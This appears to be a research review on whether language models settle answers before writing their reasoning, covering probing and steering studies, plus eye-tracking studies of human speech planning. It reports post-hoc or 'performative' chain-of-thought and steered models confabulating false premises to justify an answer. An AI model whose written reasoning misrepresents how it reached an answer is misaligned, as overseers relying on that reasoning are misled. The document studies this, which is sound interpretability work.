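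A word can be decodable even when it is several tokens away. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far better than they predicted the eighth token of ordinary text. Patching showed, however, that most of the models didn't use that information at the break. A rhyme narrows the options for one word, which ordinary prose rarely does.

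Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found a similar contrast without using probes. They trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed the hidden states for each prompt into one of 256 codes. They did the same for the final-layer state that produces each later token, using 64 codes. Then they measured how much the code *a* for the prompt reveals about the code *b* for a later token:

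*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

This quantity, mutual information, is 0 if the codes are unrelated and increases as one becomes more predictive of the other. In sentences from an invented grammar, it had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value at ten tokens ahead. Two-layer probes on a larger model for the same grammar were clearly better than chance only for the next token, so they did not detect a weaker relationship that extended further.

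In the second task, the model had to find a path through a network from point 1 to point 2. With the links 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2, it could answer 1, 9, 5, 2 or 1, 3, 7, 2. Here the mutual information stayed high along the path. On short paths, it was even higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as expected if the model worked backwards from the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task, but they did not measure it in natural language. The horizon may also be longer in the network task partly because the prompt leaves less open, since the network allows only two correct paths, while a half-finished sentence in the grammar can usually continue in many ways.

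They also looked for evidence of options that the model didn't take, which the definitions of planning for language models mostly ignore. Each network contained two correct paths and a decoy that began at point 1 but didn't reach the goal. When a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction answered correctly, its prompt states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the unused correct path as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The model had therefore done something to distinguish the routes that reach the goal, including the one it didn't write down, from the decoy. This measure can't show whether it compared the two correct routes before choosing, as a passer-by might weigh the church against the bank.

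## The final answer before the written reasoning

A model may write a whole paragraph of reasoning before it answers a yes-or-no question. If a probe can predict the answer before that reasoning begins, the model may have already computed the answer and be writing a justification for it. Alternatively, the reasoning may determine the answer but usually reach the one that the question made likely. Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice probe couldn't distinguish these possibilities, partly because the explanations in that task were only one short sentence long.

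Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that models settle before they write any reasoning. They studied five instruction-tuned models, none of them trained specifically to reason at length. Two were versions of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds:

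- Anachronisms: does a sentence mix periods, for example by having someone use an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima?
- Logical Deduction: given clues about the order of three books on a shelf, is a statement about them plausible?
- Social Chemistry: is an action such as telling on people appropriate?
- Sports Understanding: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?

### Probing for "yes" and "no"

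Each task had 500 training items and 500 test items. The prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the hidden state at that last colon. Cox and colleagues shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

To build the probe, they averaged the states that came before "yes" answers, averaged those that came before "no" answers, and subtracted:

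*w* = mean "yes" state − mean "no" state

The score of a new state *x* is its cosine similarity to this direction.

Suppose each state has only two numbers. Two replies that ended in "yes" started from (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two that ended in "no" started from (1, 2) and (1, 4). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 3), so their difference, *w*, is (2, −1). A new state of (3, 1) scores (6 − 1) ÷ (√10 × √5) = 0.71, and one of (1, 3) scores −0.14. If the first reply ends in "yes" and the second in "no", the probe has ranked the pair correctly, which counts towards its AUC.

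The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models, using each model's best layer, and the models' average accuracy when they answered directly and when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.99 to 1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.81 to 0.96 | 72% | 82% |
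| Logical Deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 69% | 78% |

On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, the probe predicts the answer almost perfectly before the model writes any reasoning, and the reasoning makes little difference to average accuracy. Noticing that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima takes no intermediate steps, so a model can presumably do it while reading the question. Logical Deduction questions, such as working out the order of three books, require combining clues, and a model that writes down the result of one step can use it in the next. Cox and colleagues conclude that the model computes its answers to these questions during the reasoning.

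That is plausible, but the link between useful reasoning and low AUCs is looser than they suggest. Reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding, where the probes did much better. Within Logical Deduction, the link reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, from 65 to 90 percent correct, and its answers were also the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and the AUC for its answers was only 0.69. Some of the low AUCs may reflect guessing, since no probe can predict an answer that depends on random token sampling.

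The highest scores can't be explained by a probe that detects only whether a statement is true, though that could explain Dong and colleagues' results on stance. With reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67 percent of the Anachronisms items right. If the correct answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no", a perfect truth detector would predict this model's answers with an AUC of at most about 0.8. The probe reached 0.99, so it presumably predicted the model's mistakes too.

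The probe may still be detecting an impression of the question more than a decision about the reply. When Cox and colleagues converted the probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for Anachronisms. The researchers suggest that the model represents something like plausibility and that its answer follows from this.

### Removing and falsifying the reasoning

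If the answer exists before the reasoning, the model should be able to give it without the reasoning. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct replies, replaced the reasoning with three dots, and had the model complete the reply. At most 20 percent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on the Sports Understanding task, where 52 percent of Gemma 2 9B's answers changed.

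They also replaced the reasoning with a slightly altered version that supported the opposite answer. This reversed 52 to 78 percent of the answers on Anachronisms, depending on the model, and 10 to 38 percent on Social Chemistry.

On the Anachronisms task, the early state predicts the answer almost perfectly, yet a misleading rationale changes that answer more often than not. The early state therefore doesn't fix the answer. It predicts the answer so well partly because the model normally writes its own reasoning, which tends to agree with the answer the early state predicts. Similarly, someone who immediately thinks a sentence is anachronistic will usually explain why it is, but might change her mind if she found a good argument that it isn't, written in her own handwriting.

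### Pushing towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the probe direction affects the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered the model at the probe's best layer, adding a multiple of *w* to push towards "yes" or subtracting one to push towards "no". In the two-number example, adding 2*w* to the "no" state (1, 3) gives (5, 1), which scores 0.79.

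Any large change to a model's states might disrupt its reasoning and so change some answers. For comparison, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to *w*. In the example, (1, 2) is one such direction. Adding twice that to (1, 3) gives (3, 7), which is an equally large change but leaves *x* · *w* at −1. Adding large multiples of these random directions changed up to about half of the answers, which is the share that random guessing would change. The probe direction changed more answers in every combination of model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

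Steering also affected the reasoning. In one Sports Understanding example, the model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. With the "yes" direction added, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a false premise that supports the steered answer. They use the term non-entailment for cases where the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For example, one steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were.

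Many of the steered replies were less purposeful than the Messi example, in which the model seems to have started with a conclusion and then produced reasons for it. A language model classified 200 of the replies as a check on its own consistency. In the first round, it labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. This last kind became more common as the steering grew stronger.

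More importantly, the steering acted on every token after the prompt, including the final answer. Constant steering towards "yes" could therefore change the answer as the model writes it, whatever the state at the colon contained. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that when the written reasoning doesn't entail the answer, the model has bypassed that reasoning, but steering the answer token would produce the same mismatch. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the early state fixes the answer by itself.

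### Changing a single token

A question-answering experiment in *What's the Plan?* avoids this problem by steering at only one token. The researchers paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". For each noun, they wrote 13 questions that suggest it as the answer and averaged the model's states at the question mark. To steer the model from one noun toward the other, they multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added the result to the model's state at the question mark of a new question.

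The answers shifted towards the other noun, and the article shifted too. When the researchers steered the models from "eye" towards "heart", "an" became less common and "a" more common. They found this in all 23 models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Both the noun and the article leading up to it therefore depend on the early state, as the forward and backward conditions require.

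Steering a model only at the question mark gives much better evidence of advance selection than steering it throughout the reply. When the steering stops at the question mark, nothing pushes the model towards "heart" as it writes the noun, so the information has to travel forward through the model's own computation. Similarly, if someone whispers "town hall" to the passer-by before every word of her directions, she may well end up saying it even if she had no destination in mind when she started. But if a single whisper before "Go" changes both the turns and the destination, she must have carried the new destination through the words in between.

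*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example using a tool that converts states from the middle layers into words. In Gemma-3-4B, the answer "Canberra" ranked first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written any reasoning. The question mark is a natural place for an answer to form, although people often know their answer before a question ends.

The added direction is an average over many questions, so it may change the model's representation of what the question is about rather than the answer it has selected. The noun also comes only a few words after the question mark, with no reasoning in between, so the result doesn't show that an early answer would stay the same through a page of reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen's patching of a single state had little effect on which animal appeared in a story, perhaps because many animals suit a story about a garage, while a question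 usually has one best answer.

### Models trained to reason

Developers train reasoning models further, with rewards for correct final answers, so that they write long reasoning that helps them reach those answers. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probes for this model were considerably less accurate than those for the instruction-tuned models on every task except Anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the random directions, even on Anachronisms.

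They conjecture that reasoning models work out an answer mostly in the text they write, because training has rewarded text that helps with this. The early state might then contain a first guess that has little influence on the final answer. But the evidence comes from one model, GPT-OSS 20B, and the steering method may not suit it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feedforward components. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of their own steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought its design called for a different technique.

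*Why2Speak* (2026) offers some support for the conjecture. It compares models that have to decide whether to intervene, with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, a probe on the prompt predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a predictor that used only the text. This is unsurprising, since a model that answers immediately must have its answer ready when the prompt ends. With reasoning, the probes did little better than the text-only predictor for most of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. This suggests that a model with room to reason doesn't necessarily settle its answer by the end of the prompt.

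Other decisions by reasoning models can also be decoded early. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, linear probes predicted the choice with AUCs above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. The AUCs dropped when the models were about 5 percent of the way through their reasoning and later rose to nearly 1. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

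At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of these decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it generated reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

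This reasoning model behaves much like the instruction-tuned ones in the Messi example, so Cox and colleagues' result for GPT-OSS 20B doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. However, the steering again acted throughout the reply, and Esakkiraja and colleagues don't compare their probes with a predictor that uses only the prompt. The prompt alone may make the choice obvious if none of the tools fits the request.

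Removing a direction is a more direct test than adding one because it shows what happens when the model loses information it normally has. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the answer token's direction changed whether the answer was right in up to 23 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths, and in up to 55 percent for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a different task. These are the largest effects found, and removing a direction may also damage the reasoning in other ways.

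Refusals seem to form early too. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes to predict whether four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS 20B, would refuse a request. At the first token of reasoning, the probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.95. Their predictions were weak during most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

Their control was a predictor given only the first word of the reasoning. It left out the request itself, which often reveals whether a model will refuse. In another experiment, which didn't depend on probes, they cut the reasoning off at various points and had each model produce eight final replies from there. After the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the replies nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of the prompts.

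GPT-OSS 20B's refusals are therefore predictable early on, while its answers on Logical Deduction are much less predictable. The model's training is the same in both cases, so the kind of model can't fully explain the difference.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The difficulty of the question appears to matter a great deal. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, both much larger than the models in the studies of length and topic. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning:

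- A probe combined hidden states from many tokens, giving more weight to the informative ones.
- In forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and had the model choose an answer at once.
- A second language model read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, well before the answer was clear from the text. In 215 of 522 replies, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's answer a probability of at least 90 percent from start to finish. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

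One of these questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times, while the probe's prediction barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language, then switched when the model's written reasoning mentioned the difference. Second thoughts like this appeared in 4.5 percent of the steps in less confident replies and 2.0 percent of those in confident ones.

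"Performative" is a strong word for what the experiment shows. The model can answer without the rest of its reasoning when forced to, but being forced may be what makes it choose an answer. The later steps might also be a real check that usually finds no errors. Still, two quite different methods both show that the answer is available early on easy questions, which is hard to explain if the model works out the answer only in the text. Simple linear probes on single tokens performed near chance here, so earlier failures to find an answer in the middle of long reasoning may be due more to the probe than to the model.

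The probe could also decode the answer earlier in larger models. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on the same MMLU-Redux questions. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model needs several steps to work out.

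Some tasks can't be answered early. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than guessing. For a model trained on the task, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.5 until the count reached the last digit, then 0.97. This is expected because every further digit can reverse the answer.

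In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when reasoning models settle on an answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. They kept only cases where the full reasoning had clearly made the model more confident. Confidence typically rose in one large jump. Depending on the task, the jump came 43 to 68 percent of the way through the reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B and 13 to 23 percent of the way through in a version of Gemma 4.

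To check whether GPT-OSS 20B used the reasoning before the jump, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in it. Given only this altered reasoning, the model kept its answer 61 percent of the time. When they altered the numbers after the jump instead, it kept its answer 95 percent of the time. This supports Cox and colleagues' conjecture for problems that need reasoning. It can't show how common such problems are, because the selection excluded problems the model answered correctly straight away.

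Scalena and colleagues say the text after the jump has little or no effect on the answer. This is a slight overstatement, because 28 percent of the answers changed when they altered half of the numbers in that text.

### A candidate or a conclusion

Another problem is that a probe reading hidden states in the middle of the reasoning may detect the option the model is about to name instead of its final answer. A model that is weighing several options has to name them, and just before it names one, its hidden state must contain that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) therefore trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next option the model would mention.

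The first test used invented puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 percent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. Just before the model mentioned a wrong option, the probes identified that option in 97 percent of cases but the final answer in only 22 percent, compared with about 19 percent for guessing. At the end of the prompt, their accuracy on the final answer was also at chance. A larger probe did no better when given a summary of the states from before the reasoning. The model may have had an answer in a form that these probes couldn't detect, but nothing suggests that it did.

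Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Even before the model had mentioned any option, its final answer was much easier to predict than the next option it would mention. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one only 12 percent, so it was evidently not just recognising the right answer. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. Still, the contrast between the results matches the one between easy recall and problems that need several steps.

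### Predicting whether the answer will be right

A model's hidden states might also show that its reasoning is going badly before it has an answer. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, in only those replies that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a predictor based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

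The model is more likely to get hard puzzles wrong, so the probe may have been detecting difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin gave the simpler predictor basic facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it required. It then scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the improvement could be due to chance. A predictor that used only the prompt added little to what difficulty already explained. This is another reason to doubt that Dong and colleagues' probes for correctness found a plan.

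Comparing a right and a wrong reply to the same puzzle rules out differences in puzzle difficulty. The probe gave the right reply a higher score in 74 percent of 73 such pairs. This happened mainly when the wrong reply was going to state its answer sooner than the right one. A simple program that read only the visible words did just as well on these pairs, so the early signs of a mistake were already in the text. Kirin also tried steering and several other ways of using this information to improve the model's answers, but none worked.

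## Eye-tracking studies of how much speakers decide before they speak

A speaker's brain is much harder to read than a model's hidden states, so psycholinguists often study message planning by recording where people look. Someone describing a picture usually looks at each thing in it about 800 milliseconds to a second before mentioning it, according to earlier work reviewed in *Watching the eyes when talking about size* (Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus, 2006). If a speaker looks at a frog, then at a fly, and says "The frog catches the fly", the timing of the two looks gives a rough idea of when she was thinking about each animal.

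It is harder to tell what a speaker is doing during each look. The gap between looking at an object and saying its name is about as long as people need to name a single object, and people look longer at objects with less common names, so they must spend much of that time searching for words. They may hardly need to look at all to choose the content. In one experiment that Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus describe, people who saw a clock for 100 milliseconds did not make many more mistakes in telling the time than people who saw it for 3 seconds. Speakers may therefore get the whole message for a simple picture from a single glance, and their later looks may show only the order in which they find the words.

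To separate the two, researchers need an object that affects the message but is never named by the speaker. Suppose the street outside the station has two churches, one much larger than the other. The passer-by will probably say "as far as the small church", but only if she has noticed the large one. She doesn't mention the large church, so she can't be looking at it to prepare its name. The timing of her first look at it therefore shows roughly when she learned that her message had to include size.

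### Noticing the second triangle

Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus turned this idea into a game for pairs of friends. In their first experiment, both players saw the same 12 pictures, arranged differently on each screen. The speaker's screen highlighted one picture, and she told her partner in her own words to click on it. Some trials included another picture that differed from the target only in size. Speakers mentioned size in 98 percent of these trials and in 27 percent of the others. In a second experiment, which used everyday objects and had fewer trials with a size contrast, the figures were 72 and 1 percent.

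When speakers began fluently in the second experiment, they mentioned size 86 percent of the time if they had looked at the other picture and 19 percent of the time if they had not. They almost never mentioned size when there was no contrast, so they must sometimes have noticed the other picture before the target was highlighted, or from the corner of an eye. The first recorded look is therefore a good but imperfect sign of when speakers added size to the message.

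The table shows when that look came, on average, relative to the start of the description.

| Pictures | What the speaker said | First look at the other picture |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | "the small triangle" | 605 ms before |
| Shapes | "the triangle, uh small one" | 88 ms after |
| Shapes | "the square with small triangles" | 34 ms before |
| Shapes | "the square with triangles, uh small ones" | 901 ms after |
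| Objects | "the small horse" | 887 ms before |
| Objects | "thee uh small horse" | 528 ms before |
| Objects | "the horse, the small one" | 14 ms before |

With almost 900 milliseconds' notice, speakers could say "the small horse" fluently. With about 500 milliseconds, they tended to stretch "the" or say "uh", which gave them time to add the adjective. With hardly any notice, they named the horse first and added its size afterwards.

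The shapes give better evidence of how much of the message speakers plan before they start talking. The adjective comes later in "the square with small triangles" than in "the small triangle", and speakers first looked at the other picture 571 milliseconds later when they said the longer phrase. If they had needed a complete message before they began, they should have looked at that picture equally far ahead of speaking in both cases. Many of them had evidently started to say "the square" before they knew that the triangles' size mattered.

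The researchers did not control when speakers looked, so these results are correlations. A speaker might have hesitated because "horse" was hard to retrieve, and the hesitation would have given her time to add the size. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus concede this. But hesitation would not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of shape, because speakers described both fluently.

### Small houses in English and Spanish

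In Spanish, unlike English, size adjectives usually follow the noun, as in "la casa pequeña" (the small house). Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2008), in *Little houses and casas pequeñas*, used this difference to test whether speakers must complete the message for even a short phrase before they begin to speak. If they must, they should notice the size contrast equally early in both languages. If they can add size separately, Spanish speakers can do so while saying "la casa".

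Thirty-two people who had learned both English and Spanish before the age of eight described highlighted pictures on a screen of 20, in one session in English and another in Spanish. In fluent descriptions that mentioned size, speakers first looked at the contrasting picture 482 milliseconds before the phrase in English and 108 milliseconds before it in Spanish. Since the same people spoke both languages, differences between individuals can't explain the result.

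Some Spanish speakers paused between the noun and the adjective, for 440 milliseconds on average, which might have given them extra time. Without those trials, the difference between the languages shrank from 373 to 237 milliseconds. The evidence also became weaker, as the difference was statistically significant across speakers but not across pictures.

Brown-Schmidt and Konopka compared only fluent descriptions, so the result does not mean that people look around sooner when they speak English. English speakers who notice the contrast late usually can't describe it fluently and are left out of the comparison. They make a repair instead, such as "the butterfly, uh small one". Such repairs made up 34 percent of the English descriptions that mentioned size and 7 percent of the Spanish ones. Speakers may have noticed the contrast at much the same moments in both languages, but Spanish grammar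 let them use late information without a repair. This still supports the researchers' conclusion that size can enter the message separately from the thing it describes, in a unit as small as one word.

### Finishing the message before or during speech

The disagreement behind these experiments is more than a century old. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt held that a speaker starts from a whole thought and turns it into a series of words. The linguist Hermann Paul held that she assembles the parts of the thought one after another, in the order of the words. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2014), in *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation*, tested two modern versions of these positions on longer phrases:

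- **Initial Preparation:** a speaker can be fluent only if her message is complete when she starts to talk. Once she has passed it on for wording, any addition requires a costly revision, so it should cause hesitations or repairs.
- **Continuous Incrementality:** a speaker can go on adding to her message while she talks, and each addition can go straight into the sentence if its place has not yet passed.

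Both views allow the wording to proceed piece by piece during speech. They disagree about whether the content can still change without disrupting it.

In this version of the game, two neighbouring pictures out of 20 flashed or moved together, and the speaker told her partner which ones, for example "the star and the small dog are flashing". Because they did so together, she presumably included both in her message from the start. A larger star or a larger dog appeared elsewhere on the screen. In the important cases, the speaker first looked at the larger dog while she was already saying "the star". Initial Preparation predicts that she will then have trouble with "the small dog", while Continuous Incrementality predicts no trouble.

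In both experiments, each with 36 speakers, people hesitated or corrected themselves no more often when they looked that late than when they looked before speaking. When the size adjective described the star, the same delay clearly did make them less fluent, because they had no time left to say "small" before "star". When they looked after saying "the star", they were often disfluent whichever object the adjective described. Their fluency depended on whether they noticed the contrast before they reached the place for the adjective.

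This is good evidence against the strict form of Initial Preparation. However, speakers may have silently corrected a finished plan. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka argue against this because the late additions showed no outward sign of a correction, but a fast enough correction might not leave one. Speakers may also have learned to expect a counterpart of a different size, since one in five of the objects they had to describe had one on the screen. They could then have started speaking with something like "the dog, whose size I may have to mention" already in mind. In that case, they would have been filling in a detail they had anticipated rather than deciding during speech to add a new one.

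Measurements of when speech began were less consistent. In the first experiment, speakers took longer to start fluent phrases when "the small star" came first than when "the small dog" came second, as expected if they prepared only the first part in advance. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

A size adjective is also optional. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka suggest that speakers may add optional words while speaking but prepare the core of a sentence, such as the verb and the people or things it relates, in advance. Their experiments could not test this, because speakers could see the core at once in the two moving pictures.

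### A tailor and two dresses

Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, asked how much speakers know about the last thing in a sentence when they have only just begun to prepare it. On one view, someone who is going to say "The tailor is cutting the dress" thinks of the tailor, finds the word, and thinks about the cutting and the dress later. On the other, the speaker starts with a rough idea of the whole event, including who does what to whom, and only then looks for the first word.

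English makes it easy to leave the dress until last. The actor normally comes first, and nothing about the dress changes the form of "the tailor". Konopka therefore reasoned that any early influence of the dress would be strong evidence for broad planning. She made four versions of each of 64 pictures:

| Version | What the tailor is cutting | Expected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | A plain dress, the only one | "The tailor is cutting the dress" |
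| B | A dress with sleeves, the only one | "The tailor is cutting the dress" |
| C | The longer of two dresses | "The tailor is cutting the long dress" |
| D | The one of two dresses that has sleeves | "The tailor is cutting the dress with sleeves" |

The speakers were 51 students at the University of Aberdeen. Each saw only one version of each event, mixed in with 106 unrelated pictures. They had to describe every picture in one sentence, as quickly as possible, so that a listener could identify the characters. Konopka analysed 1,885 sentences that began with the actor and had the expected form.

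Speech began about 2 seconds after the picture appeared. Following earlier studies, she treated looks between 200 and 600 milliseconds as mainly reflecting the message, and those between 600 and 1,800 milliseconds as mainly reflecting the search for the actor's name. She considered three possibilities. If speakers plan from left to right, the dress should briefly catch their eye but otherwise have little early influence. If they form a broad but rough message, they should identify the object and recognize that it needs a further description, but not work out that description. If they form a broad and detailed message, they should also look at the object for longer when its description will be complicated.

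In the early period, people looked less at the tailor when there were two dresses than when there was one. They also looked less at the tailor when the dress had sleeves, but this effect was about the same whether or not they had to mention the sleeves. This counts against the detailed version of early planning.

The difficulty of naming the object also mattered, but its effect depended on the description speakers needed. They looked more at harder-to-name objects when a short description such as "the long dress" was enough, but more at the actor when they needed a long one such as "the dress with sleeves". The length of the object's description had a similar effect. Konopka concludes that speakers estimated how much work the object would take and postponed it if it was a lot. The early message would then contain the dress with a "tag" marking that something about it still has to be specified.

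The object continued to influence speakers between 600 and 1,800 milliseconds, when they should have been busy with the actor's name. In every version, speakers looked at the tailor most at about 1,000 milliseconds, but they looked less often in the harder pictures, even though the words "the tailor" were the same. They also began speaking about 156 milliseconds later when there were two dresses.

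Some of this may reflect perception more than planning. A second dress or a pair of sleeves gives people more to look at, and Konopka expected such features to attract early attention under any theory. Sleeves delayed speech by about 150 milliseconds, almost as long as a second dress did, even though speakers in version B had no reason to mention them. A late start therefore doesn't reliably indicate a larger message. The second dress had the larger effect on looks after 600 milliseconds, however, which fits her account better.

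Her conclusion about a rough early message therefore depends heavily on the results for difficulty and length. These are harder to interpret because Konopka allowed in advance for effects in either direction. More looks at a hard object could mean speakers had started working on it, and fewer could mean they were putting it off. Speakers also rarely looked directly at the second dress before 600 milliseconds, so any tag they formed by then must usually have come from peripheral vision. The study gives reasonable evidence that people take in something about the last object before they search for their first word, and weaker evidence about what form this information takes in the message.

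### A rough message with details added later

These results are more compatible than the names of the theories suggest. The size-contrast experiments show that speakers can add a detail late. Konopka's results suggest that the main participants in an event are present early and that details can wait. A speaker could begin with the idea of a tailor cutting a dress that needs further description, and work out "with sleeves" while saying "The tailor is cutting". Konopka cites the size-contrast experiments to explain how speakers could leave the details until later.

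The tasks also gave speakers information at different times. Speakers can see a tailor and two dresses almost at once, but they need several looks to search a screen of 20 pictures. If the passer-by can see both churches, she may know from the start that "the church" won't be enough, but if a bus hides the large one, she can't include the difference in size until the bus moves. An experiment in which information arrives late can show that speakers can revise a message during speech, but not how often they would do so if they had all the information from the start.

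This leaves a modified version of Initial Preparation, in which speakers settle the core of the event early but not all of its details. This version would be hard to defend if speakers could also add or replace a verb or a whole participant in the middle of a fluent sentence, but none of these experiments tested whether they can.

### After a story about a frog

People rarely describe an event without any preceding context, and what they have just heard might change how they prepare the next message. Ganushchak, Konopka and Chen (2017), in *Accessibility of Referent Information Influences Sentence Planning*, played Dutch speakers a two-sentence story before each picture. Before a picture of a frog catching a fly, the story either mentioned a frog jumping into a ditch, hinted at one with a croaking noise by a pond and something green leaping away, or described a boy fishing with his father,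 with no reference to a frog. A second experiment, with different speakers, did the same for the fly.

In the frog experiment, speakers turned quickly to the frog within the first 400 milliseconds, whatever story they had heard. If speakers start with a message about the whole event, a story about either animal might change where they look first. The story made a difference only between 400 and 1,400 milliseconds, when speakers looked less at the frog if they had just heard the word "frog". A story that only hinted at the frog had a small and less reliable effect. Stories about the fly had no effect on the course of planning. In both experiments, speakers began talking after an average of about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds in every condition.

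Ganushchak and colleagues conclude that people plan such sentences piece by piece, starting with the frog. *Linear incrementality in focus and accentuation processing during sentence production* (2025) also supports piece-by-piece planning for sentences in which one part is emphasized. Both studies seem to contradict Konopka's later conclusion, although she worked on the frog study.

The difficulty of the pictures may explain part of the disagreement. In the easiest version of Konopka's task, with one plain dress, speakers also began to favour the actor well within 600 milliseconds. The broader pattern appeared when the dress had sleeves or there was a competing object. A picture of a frog and a single fly is closer to the easy version. Time pressure can't explain the difference, because it usually makes people plan less far ahead, and Konopka asked for quick descriptions while Ganushchak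 and colleagues did not. *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production* (Wheeldon and Konopka, 2023) includes speed, working memory and attention among the factors that can change how much of a sentence people plan before speaking, so there may be no single amount that speakers have ready when they start.

The frog study is also weaker evidence about messages than about words. Hearing "fly" makes the word easier to retrieve, but the speaker would have included the fly anyway because she had to mention every character in the picture. If a glance is enough to understand a simple scene, she could have had both animals in her message while looking only at the frog. The lack of an effect suggests that she had not started retrieving the word "fly", but not that the fly was missing from her message.

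### Beginning with the part that is certain

Speakers sometimes have to prepare to speak before they know the whole message. *Utterance planning under message uncertainty* (Gussow and MacDonald, 2023) gives the example of a woman who is asked what she wants for dinner. She knows she wants salad but hasn't decided on the main dish, so she can mention the salad first and use the time to think.

Their experiments tested this by recording word order and when speech began, without tracking eye movements. In the first experiment, 66 students saw two pairs of objects, one on each side of a screen. After 2.2 seconds, a grey background showed which pair to name, in a phrase such as "the vest and the pear". In half of the trials, one object appeared in both pairs, so speakers knew they would need its name whichever side turned grey. In the other trials, all four objects were different.

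Gussow and MacDonald estimated statistically that speakers put the certain object first about 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Speakers also began slightly sooner when they used this order. The preference remained when the researchers left out 13 students who mentioned the repeated picture as part of their strategy. It appeared again when people typed their answers, and when a question, instead of a repeated picture, made one object more likely.

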